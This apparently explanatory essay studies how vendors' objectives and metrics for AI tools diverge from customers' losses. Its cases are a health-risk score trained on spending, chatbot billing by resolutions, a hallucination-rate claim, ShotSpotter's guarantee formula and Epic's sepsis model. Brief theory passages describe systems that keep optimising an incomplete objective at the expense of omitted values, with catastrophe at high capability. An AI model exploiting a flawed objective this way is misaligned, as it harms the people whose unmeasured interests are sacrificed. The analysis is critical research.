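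But at any given score, Black patients were less healthy than White patients, with more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Drawing on other studies, Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that the blood pressure gap alone implies a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the diabetes gap a 30% difference.

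The reason is that Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and distrust of doctors. Even a perfect forecast of spending would have ranked these patients below equally ill White patients. Eliminating the tool's errors would therefore not fix this problem, though it would fix Y's problem with accuracy.

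To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different labels. The table shows what share of each total came from the patients in each model's top 3%. Avoidable spending means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Total spending | Avoidable spending | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
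|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer had a reason for choosing spending, since the programmes exist partly to save money. But they save it by preventing emergencies, and the model trained on avoidable spending found more avoidable spending than the total-spending model did. The model trained on chronic conditions found about 40% more illness than the total-spending model and almost as much avoidable spending. So a health system could have done better with another label whether it wanted to help the sickest patients or cut its bills.

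The study's best-known finding is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a vendor could have achieved, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions.

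Changing the threshold cannot fix the score, because a threshold only sets how far down the list a hospital goes, and the list is ranked by expected spending. In the simulation, Black patients were under-represented at every cutoff above the 50th percentile. Converting the scores into expected numbers of illnesses would not change the ranking. A lower threshold for Black patients, if the law allowed it, would narrow the gap between the two groups. Within each group, though, someone who was ill but rarely saw a doctor would still rank too low.

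Doctors' judgement did not make up the difference either. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could explain that gap. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%, but that requires a second model trained on a different label, which goes beyond post-processing.

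The other two conditions also hold. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, so the vendor could have foreseen the problem, although the whole industry used the same label. A better alternative was also available. After the study's researchers contacted the vendor, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the vendor then replaced the label with an index of health and spending, changing nothing else, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

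### Failures of other kinds

After the study appeared, two New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, telling it to show that its software was not discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. Optum, the group's business services arm, blamed misuse. In a statement quoted by Healthcare Finance News, it said the model was "highly predictive of cost", that "the use of the model by the health system customer" was misleading, and that doctors were meant to weigh other information too.

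Misuse is a good defence when a customer uses a tool for a purpose it wasn't made for, or ignores a threshold that would have suited the customer's needs. That defence seems weak here, because Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs so that health systems could target help, and this health system used it that way. Optum's claim about predicting cost was true, but it described the vendor's objective rather than the customer's purpose.

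Specification failure differs from false advertising. Setting A finds 60% of sick people, so a vendor that advertises 90% sensitivity for it has made a false claim, whatever its objective was. If the vendor instead advertises A as 96.1% accurate, the claim is true, but the vendor may still have sold Y the wrong product.

A large loss also does not prove that the objective was wrong. Y loses 3,925 under setting B, but if nobody could have built a better tool, its regret is zero and the loss reflects weak capability. The vendor can then keep its objective and reduce the loss with better data or a better model.

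A change of population can turn a good choice into a bad one. Suppose Y moves the tool to a younger group in which only 50 of 10,000 people are sick, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Setting B now misses 5 people and raises about 1,493 false alarms, for a loss of 1,743. Setting A misses 20 and raises 199, for a loss of 1,199. The vendor was right to give Y setting B for the original group, and Y's loss from each kind of error has not changed. But if the vendor knew about the younger group from the start, testing on the older one was part of the specification, and the vendor is at fault.

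Harm that the customer does not bear is not in itself a specification failure towards that customer. Setting A serves a hospital that weighs errors as X does, even if its patients weigh them as Y does. *Aligned with Whom* (2022) calls serving the operator's goals direct alignment. Social alignment also accounts for externalities, which are effects on people who have neither agreed to them nor been compensated. Rudner and Toner likewise note that a well-specified system can do harm if its designer is indifferent to that harm. If the vendor supplied the system to serve patients, the test can be run again with their losses. The health-risk score fails either way, because it harmed patients and the health system was also paying for a programme that reached less illness than it could have.

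### Hard cases

**A calibrated score with a free threshold** normally passes, because each customer can apply its own cost ratio. It can still fail if the score is too coarse. Suppose the screening tool reports only two probabilities, 61% for the people flagged at setting A and 2.1% for everyone else. Both are calibrated. But 2.1% is just above Y's threshold, so Y follows up all 10,000 people and loses 9,500, compared with 3,925 under setting B. In the 2.1% group, the vendor has merged people who have a 10.8% chance of disease with people who have a 0.6% chance, and Y cannot separate them.

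Selling the same score as a fixed flag can change whether a mismatch counts as a specification failure, even though the model and its training objective are unchanged. If Y receives only A's flags, its best option is to ignore them and follow up everyone, which leaves it 5,575 worse off than under B. The fault lies in how the vendor packaged the model, and the vendor can correct it without retraining.

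A customer's failure to state its costs does not excuse the vendor if every plausible cost ratio leads to the same choice. The vendor needs to know only that a miss is worse than 8.2 false alarms to prefer B to A. It could work that out without asking if the disease kills quickly when untreated. If plausible ratios fall on both sides of 8.2, the vendor should ask the customer, or supply the score and let the customer decide.

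**Customers with conflicting costs.** If X and Y both buy the tool with a single fixed setting, it will be wrong for one of them. If the vendor could easily have offered two settings, that customer has suffered a specification failure. When only one setting is possible, as with a public warning siren, the comparison should include only alternatives that everyone would have to share, and the test cannot determine whose losses matter more. B has the smaller total loss, but adding the losses together assumes that a false alarm is equally bad for X and Y.

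Y might be mistaken about its own costs and tell the vendor that its ratio is 5 when it is really 50. The test uses the real loss, but the vendor usually has no way of knowing it, so condition 1 fails and the mistake is Y's. This changes when the vendor knows better. A specialist could notice that the German bank's loss table made no sense, because it had different entries for two identical refusals. Health systems that accepted predicted spending as a measure of need were relying on a company that knew far more about such predictions than they did.

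### Objectives that leave something out

In most of these cases, the vendor's objective includes the right errors but weights them incorrectly. An objective can also omit something the customer values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, any such omission eventually does unlimited damage.

In one model, the world has several attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so an AI system can't keep increasing all the attributes forever. The person gives the system an objective that covers only some attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because if one were any higher, the system could reduce it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute the objective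 includes.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement first raises the total to 20, when all four reach 5 units, so anyone who checked the site at that point would have thought the objective was good. But the system continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero, which lowers the total to 14.1.

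In this example, the damage stops when diversity and well-being fall to zero and no longer take up any attention. The general theorem assumes that cutting an attribute always frees resources, however low it already is, and that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second assumption holds, for instance, if each attribute has diminishing returns on the resources it uses and some technical conditions are met. Under these assumptions, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, utility ends up below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes.

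The result depends on a fixed objective and a system that pursues it without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the damage disappears if the system holds the omitted attributes constant, though this is hard when nobody has a full list of them. Regularly updating the objective to cover whatever the person currently cares about most also works, if the system moves slowly enough between updates and wastes nothing. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

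Vendors revise their products, so the theorem doesn't predict disaster for their customers. It also doesn't fit the screening tool, because raising accuracy doesn't come at the expense of anyone's health and Y's loss is bounded. It fits recommendation systems better, where revenue can grow at the expense of well-being. There it also bears on the first condition of the test, since a vendor that knows its customers value well-being but leaves it out because it is hard to measure cannot claim ignorance.

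In later theoretical work, the danger also grows with capability. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study systems that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe, a system with suitably limited capability produces valuable results, and a highly competent one is catastrophic. They also observe that most known cases of systems exploiting flawed objectives have been benign, and that designers could typically fix them by changing the objective.

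Rudner and Toner expected that specification problems in simple, narrow applications would rarely cause major harm, partly because people would often notice them quickly. The health-risk score is evidence against this. It had one narrow task, and by industry estimates tools like it scored roughly 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace its fault to the label only because they had unusual access to its inputs, outputs and objective.

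## What contracts promise, bill and insure

Commercial contracts favour things that are easy to count. A vendor and a customer can both check a detection rate or the number of closed conversations, but they can't easily check how many sales the customer lost because a chatbot annoyed people. Health data has a similar gap. Insurance claims record a patient's spending to the dollar, but no single figure records how much care the patient needs.

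### Why vendors settle on countable events

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the danger of paying for what is easy to count in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If an hour on a measured task is as tiring as an hour on an unmeasured one, even a small bonus draws all the effort to the measured task, because the worker can earn more by switching without working any harder. If the employer needs both tasks done, and the worker would do a reasonable amount of each for a flat wage, the employer should pay no bonus. Teachers are the standard example, since pay tied to test scores rewards them for neglecting whatever the tests leave out.

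The vendor of a customer-service chatbot is measured on closing conversations but not on giving correct, useful answers. The two often go together because a good answer ends a conversation, but the vendor can also end conversations by other means, such as hiding the button that summons a human. A flat subscription would remove the incentive to do this, but it would also remove the reward for resolving more problems. The argument for flat pay assumes that the worker has some other reason to do a decent job, which for a vendor is mostly the hope of a renewal.

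Customers could instead try to write the unmeasured task into the contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, explains why this is hard by comparing an AI system's reward function to an employment contract. Contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee some situations, can't describe others precisely and couldn't prove to a court that others had occurred. Human workers use law and custom to fill many of the gaps. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, but a robot rewarded only for delivering boxes may knock it over. Lost sales are hard to cover in a contract because they are hard to prove. Both parties know that a bad chatbot drives shoppers away, but neither can show that a particular shopper left because of it.

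Vendors also sell one product to many customers. Customers X and Y would need different promises about the same screening tool, and a vendor with a thousand customers would have to negotiate a thousand cost ratios. A single accuracy figure takes much less work to produce. Vendors have a fair reason not to make guarantees about a customer's actual losses, since these depend partly on what the customer does. A hospital that ignored the tool's alerts would lose patients however good the tool was, and the vendor would be paying for the hospital's mistakes.

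Once the parties have agreed on a measure, the customer still has to decide how payment should depend on it. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a customer who pays a vendor to train a classifier but can't see how much effort the vendor puts in, such as how many training examples it collects. The customer can only test the finished classifier on a limited number of cases, so a vendor that made little effort may still score well by luck. Under reasonable assumptions, the contract that gets the desired effort with the smallest budget pays a fixed sum if the score passes a threshold and nothing otherwise. When the vendor can choose between only two levels of effort, designing the contract is equivalent to designing a statistical test of which level it chose.

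The score in that model is accuracy, so the contract buys effort towards accuracy. It would do so very efficiently, but accuracy is the wrong target for Y. The same logic should apply to a score that weights errors by cost, provided that more effort still tends to raise the score. The need for somebody to supply the weights stops customers from writing such contracts.

### Paying for resolved conversations

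Some vendors of customer-service software bill by a countable event. Their customers are businesses, and the people who write to those businesses, here called shoppers, are affected persons. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* puts Zendesk's charge at about $2 per automated resolution, or $1.50 for customers who commit to a volume in advance. HubSpot, a rival, used to charge $1 for each conversation its agent handled and now charges $0.50 for each one resolved.

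On 18 May 2026, Zendesk introduced new rules for counting resolutions. If a human agent has to finish the job, the conversation is an "assisted escalation". If the AI agent answers and the shopper doesn't ask for clarification, give feedback or request a human, Zendesk waits 72 hours for a follow-up. A language model then evaluates whether the AI agent satisfactorily resolved the request. If so, the conversation becomes a "verified resolution", and if not, a "contained resolution". Only verified resolutions count against the customer's allowance.

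This is stricter than some of the rules Zendesk introduced in August 2024. Those rules already required an AI check for chatbot conversations, but certain automatic email replies counted as resolutions if nobody added a reply within 72 hours. Zendesk described no further check for these emails, so a case could have counted as resolved even if the shopper never opened the email.

Vendors argue that charging by result aligns their interests with their customers'. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) makes this case for its agent Fin. Intercom earned money only when Fin resolved a conversation, so its revenue depended on Fin's performance, and customers could compare the fee with the cost of human staff. Fin's average resolution rate rose every month, reaching 67% by March 2026. Billing by the word or by the hour would give a vendor no comparable reason to improve.

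That month Intercom nevertheless replaced resolutions with "outcomes". An outcome occurs when Fin completes an action the customer configured, which can include collecting information and then passing the case to a human. Some customers want a person to confirm a disputed transaction or a subscription change, and Intercom had earned nothing for Fin's work on those cases.

The new measure removes one bad incentive, because Intercom no longer loses its fee when Fin makes a hand-off that the customer planned. But it also ties the fee less closely to the shopper's experience. A completed procedure shows that Fin did what it was set up to do, but Fin can complete a badly designed procedure without helping anyone.

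Both companies' definitions of a resolution are weakest when a customer stops replying. The Pricing Conundrum describes a hypothetical furniture shopper who gives up on a chatbot and buys from a competitor, and a loyal one who decides that returning an item is not worth the trouble. Both stop writing, and both conversations can pass an automated check. A language model that reads the transcript may detect an irrelevant answer, but it is much less likely to detect a plausible answer that was wrong, or a correct one that left the shopper too irritated to continue.

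### Fifty extra resolutions

In an invented example, a retailer's AI agent handles 1,000 conversations a month, and the vendor charges $1 for each of the 670 that count as resolved. The vendor then makes human staff harder to reach. Fifty shoppers who would have spoken to someone give up instead, and their conversations count as resolved. Each abandonment costs the retailer $20 in lost business, but the retailer saves $6 for each conversation its staff don't have to handle. The table compares this change with a real improvement, in which the agent solves fifty more shoppers' problems.

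| Monthly effect | Fifty more shoppers helped | Fifty shoppers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's extra fees | $50 | $50 |
| Retailer's extra fees | −$50 | −$50 |
| Retailer's saving in staff time | $300 | $300 |
| Retailer's lost business | $0 | −$1,000 |
| Net effect on the retailer | $250 | −$750 |

In both cases the bill is the same and the resolution rate rises from 67% to 72%. A manager who looked only at fees and staff costs would think the retailer had gained $250 either way. The vendor earns $50 by causing the retailer a $750 loss. The retailer comes out ahead only if each abandonment costs it less than $5.

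Suppose the vendor adds a check like Zendesk's, and the check rejects 40 of the 50 false resolutions. The vendor's gain falls to $10, which makes the change less tempting. But if the vendor has already made the change, the retailer still loses $710, because such checks mainly protect customers from paying for bad service, and most of the loss comes from the bad service itself.

These numbers are made up, and real vendors may never behave this way. Customers often control the hand-off settings themselves, and a vendor that drives away a customer's shoppers risks losing the account if the customer notices. The vendor's count of resolutions would not show any lost sales, but a retailer could detect them by giving a random half of its shoppers an easy route to a human and comparing what the two groups later buy.

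### A hallucination rate of one in 100,000

Other vendors advertise or guarantee an error rate. Pieces Technologies (2023) sells software that summarizes the condition and treatment of hospital patients. In August 2023 it announced that the software had written more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement generated by an AI model. The company said it guaranteed the rate by contract, through a programme called SafeRead. A rate just below 0.1% would still allow nearly 1,000 severe errors in a million summaries.

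Pieces later advertised a rate of less than one in 100,000, a hundred times lower. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement over this and related claims, alleging that Pieces had misled hospitals about its products' accuracy and safety. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the products. According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, the state called the advertised rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that advertising it might have broken the state's deceptive trade practices law.

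Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. In a statement reported in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said the attorney general's announcement misrepresented the agreement, which dealt only with how Pieces reported hallucination rates and never mentioned safety. The settlement imposed no financial penalty. It also did not resolve the factual dispute, so the case is poor evidence of how often the software made mistakes.

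Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) explains that if Pieces advertises a metric, the settlement requires it to disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure. Kelley Drye adds that Pieces can have an independent auditor substantiate the claim instead. The company must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable risks and limitations, including the chance of injury from inaccurate output. The agreement lasts five years and doesn't require the software to reach any particular level of accuracy.

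How a rate this low is calculated matters a great deal. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Pieces selects summaries at random and has a second AI system compare them with the medical records. If that system flags a possible severe hallucination, a doctor reviews the summary and corrects it. By this account, no doctor looks at errors that the second system misses, so the count can be too low. The sample must also be large. As a rule of thumb, a reviewer who finds no errors in *n* cases can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is under one in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 reviewed summaries with no severe hallucinations.

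Even with an accurate error rate, a hospital could not calculate its expected loss from that figure alone. As Pieces pointed out, no industry-wide standard exists for classifying such errors, and the company spent several years developing its own. The vendor therefore decides which errors count as severe. A hospital also needs to know how often staff would catch an error before it did harm, and an advertised rate can change that, because a nurse who believes that only one summary in 100,000 contains a serious mistake has little reason to check summaries against the record.

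### ShotSpotter's accuracy figures

ShotSpotter is a gunfire detection system used in more than 160 cities, most of them American. Its vendor, SoundThinking, installs microphones, uses software to filter out most other loud noises, and has employees review the rest before they alert the police. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), which replies to a group that campaigns against the system, gives an accuracy of 97% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

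Those numbers depend on police departments reporting suspected errors, according to Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned. SoundThinking reviews each report and decides whether the alert was false, the system missed or mislocated a shooting, or the report itself was mistaken. Every alert that nobody challenges counts as correct, just as silence counts as success in chatbot billing. In 2022 the company sent 270,367 alerts, and the auditors calculated an accuracy of 97.63%, with false alarms making up 0.36% of alerts.

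Edgeworth Economics tested whether departments that seldom report errors were inflating the result. Removing them lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, so they weren't inflating it much. But the test assumes that the remaining departments can recognize a false alarm, and the University of Michigan (2022) explains why they often can't. Officers have to go to the scene and find evidence that the noise was something else, such as the remains of fireworks. In many cases they find nothing that settles the matter.

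City auditors have instead counted how often police found evidence of a shooting. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) reports that 4,556 of 50,176 police responses to alerts, or 9.1%, turned up evidence of a gun crime. The share is 10.9% excluding responses with no recorded result. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) gives a more detailed breakdown for June 2023.

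| Result of police response | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, for example firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

New York officers recorded 47 false alarms that month, compared with the three or four expected at SoundThinking's national rate for 2022. The larger disagreement is over the 771 unconfirmed alerts. Between 13% and 95% of all alerts were correct, depending on how many of these were gunfire. SoundThinking argues that the recording is evidence of a shot, and the police told the auditors that later investigation might confirm more cases, although they don't track this. Both objections have some merit, since a person can fire a gun without officers finding a witness, victim or shell casing. The audit's 13% is therefore a lower bound on the share of alerts that were correct. The vendor's 97% is no more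 reliable as an estimate, because it counts every unconfirmed alert as correct.

Controlled trials could narrow the range, and critics say SoundThinking has done too few. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that the company largely skipped the validation testing expected of forensic methods and that its accuracy claims have no legitimate scientific basis. Trials with real guns can measure how many shots a system detects. ICJIA's *Police Technology*, a review by an Illinois state agency, cites a 2002 experiment in which ShotSpotter detected 81% of shots. Estimating false alarms is harder because testers would need to know the true source of thousands of ordinary bangs.

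### A guarantee that rewards extra alerts

The contract with New York's police has a guarantee metric of its own. It sets a target of 90%, which the parties calculate as

alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed by the sensors + shootings wrongly dismissed).

The formula counts false alarms as alerts sent, in both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so they raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, SoundThinking sent 105 alerts and failed to report 30 shootings, which gives 105/135, or 78%. It could have reached 90% by detecting more of the 30, or by sending 165 more alerts (270/300), even if every one was a car backfiring. The auditors do not accuse the company of padding its alerts in this way.

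The score doesn't measure sensitivity either, though it looks like it does. In June 2023, 122 of 940 alerts led to confirmed shootings. With that many alerts, a system could miss about 104 shootings and still meet the 90% target. It would then have detected 122 of 226 confirmed shootings, or 54%.

Missing the target costs SoundThinking little. If its score in a borough falls below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, the police receive a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees, about 15% of the borough's total for the quarter. According to the auditors' figures, Manhattan fell short in eight months of 2022. Saig and colleagues recommend this kind of threshold contract, with one fixed payment above the threshold and another below it, but this one uses a score that a vendor can raise without detecting anything.

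SoundThinking disputes the claim that its contracts don't hold it responsible for false alerts. It says they guarantee 90% accuracy, counting both false positives and false negatives, and that customers pay less if it falls short. Customers therefore have a reason to report errors. This formula is better than New York's, under which reporting a false alarm would not have changed the score. But it gives a false alarm and a missed shooting the same weight, and it still depends on officers proving that a noise wasn't gunfire.

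False alarms mostly waste police time. In June 2023, officers spent about 427 hours at the scenes of unconfirmed and unfounded alerts, counting only the first unit to arrive. The system also alerted them to 33 confirmed shootings that nobody had reported to 911. That is about 25 fruitless visits, or 13 hours, for each additional confirmed shooting, though some of the unconfirmed alerts were probably real. The three-year renewal cost $22 million, or roughly $18,500 per additional confirmed shooting at June's rate. Officers also arrived about a minute and a half sooner after alerts than after 911 calls about outdoor gunfire.

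Finding someone who is bleeding in the street may well be worth 25 wasted visits, and the department argued that losing the system would endanger officers and the public. But it hadn't calculated whether the exchange was worthwhile, and it wasn't recording the data that would make this easy to do. When the auditors recommended better performance standards, the police replied that they were open to suggestions but had not received a specific one. A standard that counted both missed shootings and wasted visits, with a weight for each, would suit the purpose better than the existing formula, though the two sides would have to agree on how to treat unconfirmed alerts.

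It is less clear that ShotSpotter is a specification failure under the previous section's test. The audit shows that the guarantee leaves out a loss that the police bear. It doesn't show that SoundThinking could have supplied a setting with fewer false alarms and almost as many detections, and the contract is a poor way to find out. The police also agreed to the guarantee's formula.

### Whether competition closes the gap

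One objection is that customers can leave a vendor whose measure ignores their losses for a rival that offers a better one. There is some evidence of this in customer service, where several vendors are competing openly over what a customer should have to pay for. HubSpot moved from charging for every conversation its agent handled to charging half as much for each resolved one. Zendesk doesn't deduct conversations that fail its check from a customer's allowance.

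However, vendors can only compete on differences that buyers see. Prices and resolution rates are easy to compare, so vendors have reason to improve them. But a retailer that can't see which shoppers gave up can't reward a vendor whose agent loses fewer of them. Competition over resolution rates could even make the problem worse, because a vendor that made human staff easy to reach would look less capable than its rivals.

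Buyers of gunshot detection have had few vendors to choose from. The City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025) reports that other vendors either offered no audio detection of gunshots or couldn't cover the existing area at an acceptable cost. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter and was still looking for a replacement more than two years later, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. Lum's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay.

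SoundThinking cites its 99% customer retention rate as a sign that its system works very well. Retention is good evidence of satisfaction when customers have alternatives and can tell how well a product performs. Both conditions are doubtful here. In *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, Blake (2026) judged Detroit's system against three benefits the company advertises, including faster responses and help in finding evidence, and concluded that it delivered none. A month later the city council renewed the contract by five votes to four (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). The councillors were also weighing privacy and a cost of $2.1 million, so the vote is weak evidence about accuracy either way.

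Outside information can make competition work better. New York's audit gave other cities a method of counting that SoundThinking's own figures didn't provide, and independent validation studies have done the same for hospital alarms. Legal rules can also steer competition. For example, hiring vendors advertise the ratios that discrimination law examines. In each case, someone other than the vendor has to choose the measure and collect the data.

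### What public buyers ask for

Governments can demand such data before they buy. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI to federal agencies. M-25-21, which covers how agencies use AI, requires them to test systems before deploying them for "high-impact" uses, which significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must also assess the likely effects of these systems and keep monitoring their performance. M-25-22, which covers purchasing, encourages performance-based contracts and directs agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor.

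These rules require an agency to look for harm but let it choose the measure. An agency could test a fraud detector thoroughly, monitor it every month and still judge it by accuracy. The general requirements don't make the agency write down how many false accusations it would accept to catch one more fraud.

Cities have fewer staff to work this out. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025) and found that cities often acquire AI tools outside the conventional purchasing process, for instance when a department accepts a free trial or makes a purchase too small to need competing bids. The officials who would ask about error rates then never see the product. The advice in the Open Contracting Partnership's guide helps only if a procurement officer handles the contract. The guide tells public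 buyers to have vendors disclose their models' limitations, to put procedures for incidents and for withdrawing a faulty update into the contract, and to consider who would be liable for failures.

Even a formal contract review may focus on matters other than the vendor's incentives. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) gives procedural reasons for his refusal to register the city's ShotSpotter renewal in February 2025. The renewal included an extra year that the city's rules didn't allow, and the police had signed it without the necessary legal approvals. The comptroller also repeated the criticism that the contract gave the vendor no incentive to reduce false positives, but his office had no power to reject the renewal on that ground.

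### What triggers a payment

Guarantees and insurance attach money to poor performance, but how much they protect customers depends on the event that triggers payment. The fraud-detection guarantee mentioned earlier pays only when the detection rate falls below 98%, so false alarms alone never give the bank a claim.

Insurance for AI errors can work in a similar way. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun offering cover developed by Armilla, a start-up. The policies pay legal costs and damages when someone harmed by an AI tool's poor performance sues the company that used it, but only if the tool performed worse than the insurer initially expected. Armilla's example was a chatbot whose rate of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. If a chatbot was wrong 5% of the time from the start, and the company using it lost a lawsuit over one of those errors,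 the company would presumably have to pay the costs and damages itself.

Insurers have good reasons to use a measured rate, because they can price the risk from test results and neither side can easily exaggerate a figure that both can check. Crop insurers do something similar when they pay farmers according to rainfall instead of inspecting each field. The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the index will not match the policyholder's loss.

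The screening tool shows how large that risk can be. Suppose Y uses setting A, which is 96.1% accurate, and has a policy that pays if accuracy falls below 95%. In one year the tool misses 300 sick people instead of the usual 200, while false alarms stay at 190. With 490 errors, it is still 95.1% accurate, so the insurer pays nothing even though Y's loss has risen by 5,000. In another year the tool misses the usual 200 people but raises 310 false alarms. Accuracy falls to 94.9% and the insurer pays, though Y's loss has risen by only 120.

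The insurer could instead count each miss as fifty errors and each false alarm as one, and pay when the total exceeded an agreed limit. This total would be no harder to verify than accuracy, because both use the same two counts. But the insurer would have to set a separate limit and price for each cost ratio, and Y would have to know its own ratio before signing.

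## Sepsis alarms sold to hospitals

Hospitals have better evidence about sepsis alarms than about Pieces' summaries, because they store the alarms' scores and can later compare them with each patient's outcome. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe one such alarm, the Epic Sepsis Model, as perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. About four in ten American acute-care hospitals use electronic record software from its vendor, Epic Systems.

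Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. Epic's tool gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. A false alarm takes up staff time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. A case the tool misses can be fatal if the staff miss it too, so an alarm is most useful for patients whom doctors would otherwise overlook.

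### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on about 405,000 hospital stays and emergency visits at three health systems, and released it in 2018. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own hospital and reported an AUROC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

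Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the tool alerted on 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. The researchers used an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range. Only 12% of the patients flagged had sepsis, so staff would have needed to evaluate about eight people to find one case. If staff had responded to every repeat alert, they would have made 109 evaluations to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

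Doctors caught many cases without the tool, giving timely antibiotics to 60% of the 1,709 septic patients it missed. The tool flagged 183 patients who had sepsis and did not get timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 patients it flagged. These figures imply that it flagged roughly 39% of the septic patients whom doctors treated promptly but only 21% of the others. Some of this difference may arise because obvious cases are easier for both doctors and software to detect, and the way Epic built the model may also contribute.

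### How doctors' decisions improved the vendor's figure

Version 1 of Epic's model was trained on a proxy for sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic counted a patient as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, who co-led the study, objected that billing practices vary between hospitals and that clinicians miss sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor.

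Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics an hour later. The orders enter the record and the patient's score rises. The hospital later bills for sepsis. An evaluation that includes scores from the whole stay counts the high score as a success because the patient had sepsis, but the doctor learned nothing from it.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of about 77,000 adults at Michigan that measured how the timing of the scores affected the tool's accuracy. The tool ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when they used only scores from before anyone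 had ordered a blood culture.

Singh said the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, and did not accuse Epic of a false calculation. Epic's AUROC could therefore be correct and still give a hospital very little information about whether the tool would warn its doctors in time.

Epic responded to the 2021 study by saying the researchers had chosen a low threshold. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", while attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. Epic said each health system has to set thresholds for each type of user. It also pointed to the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

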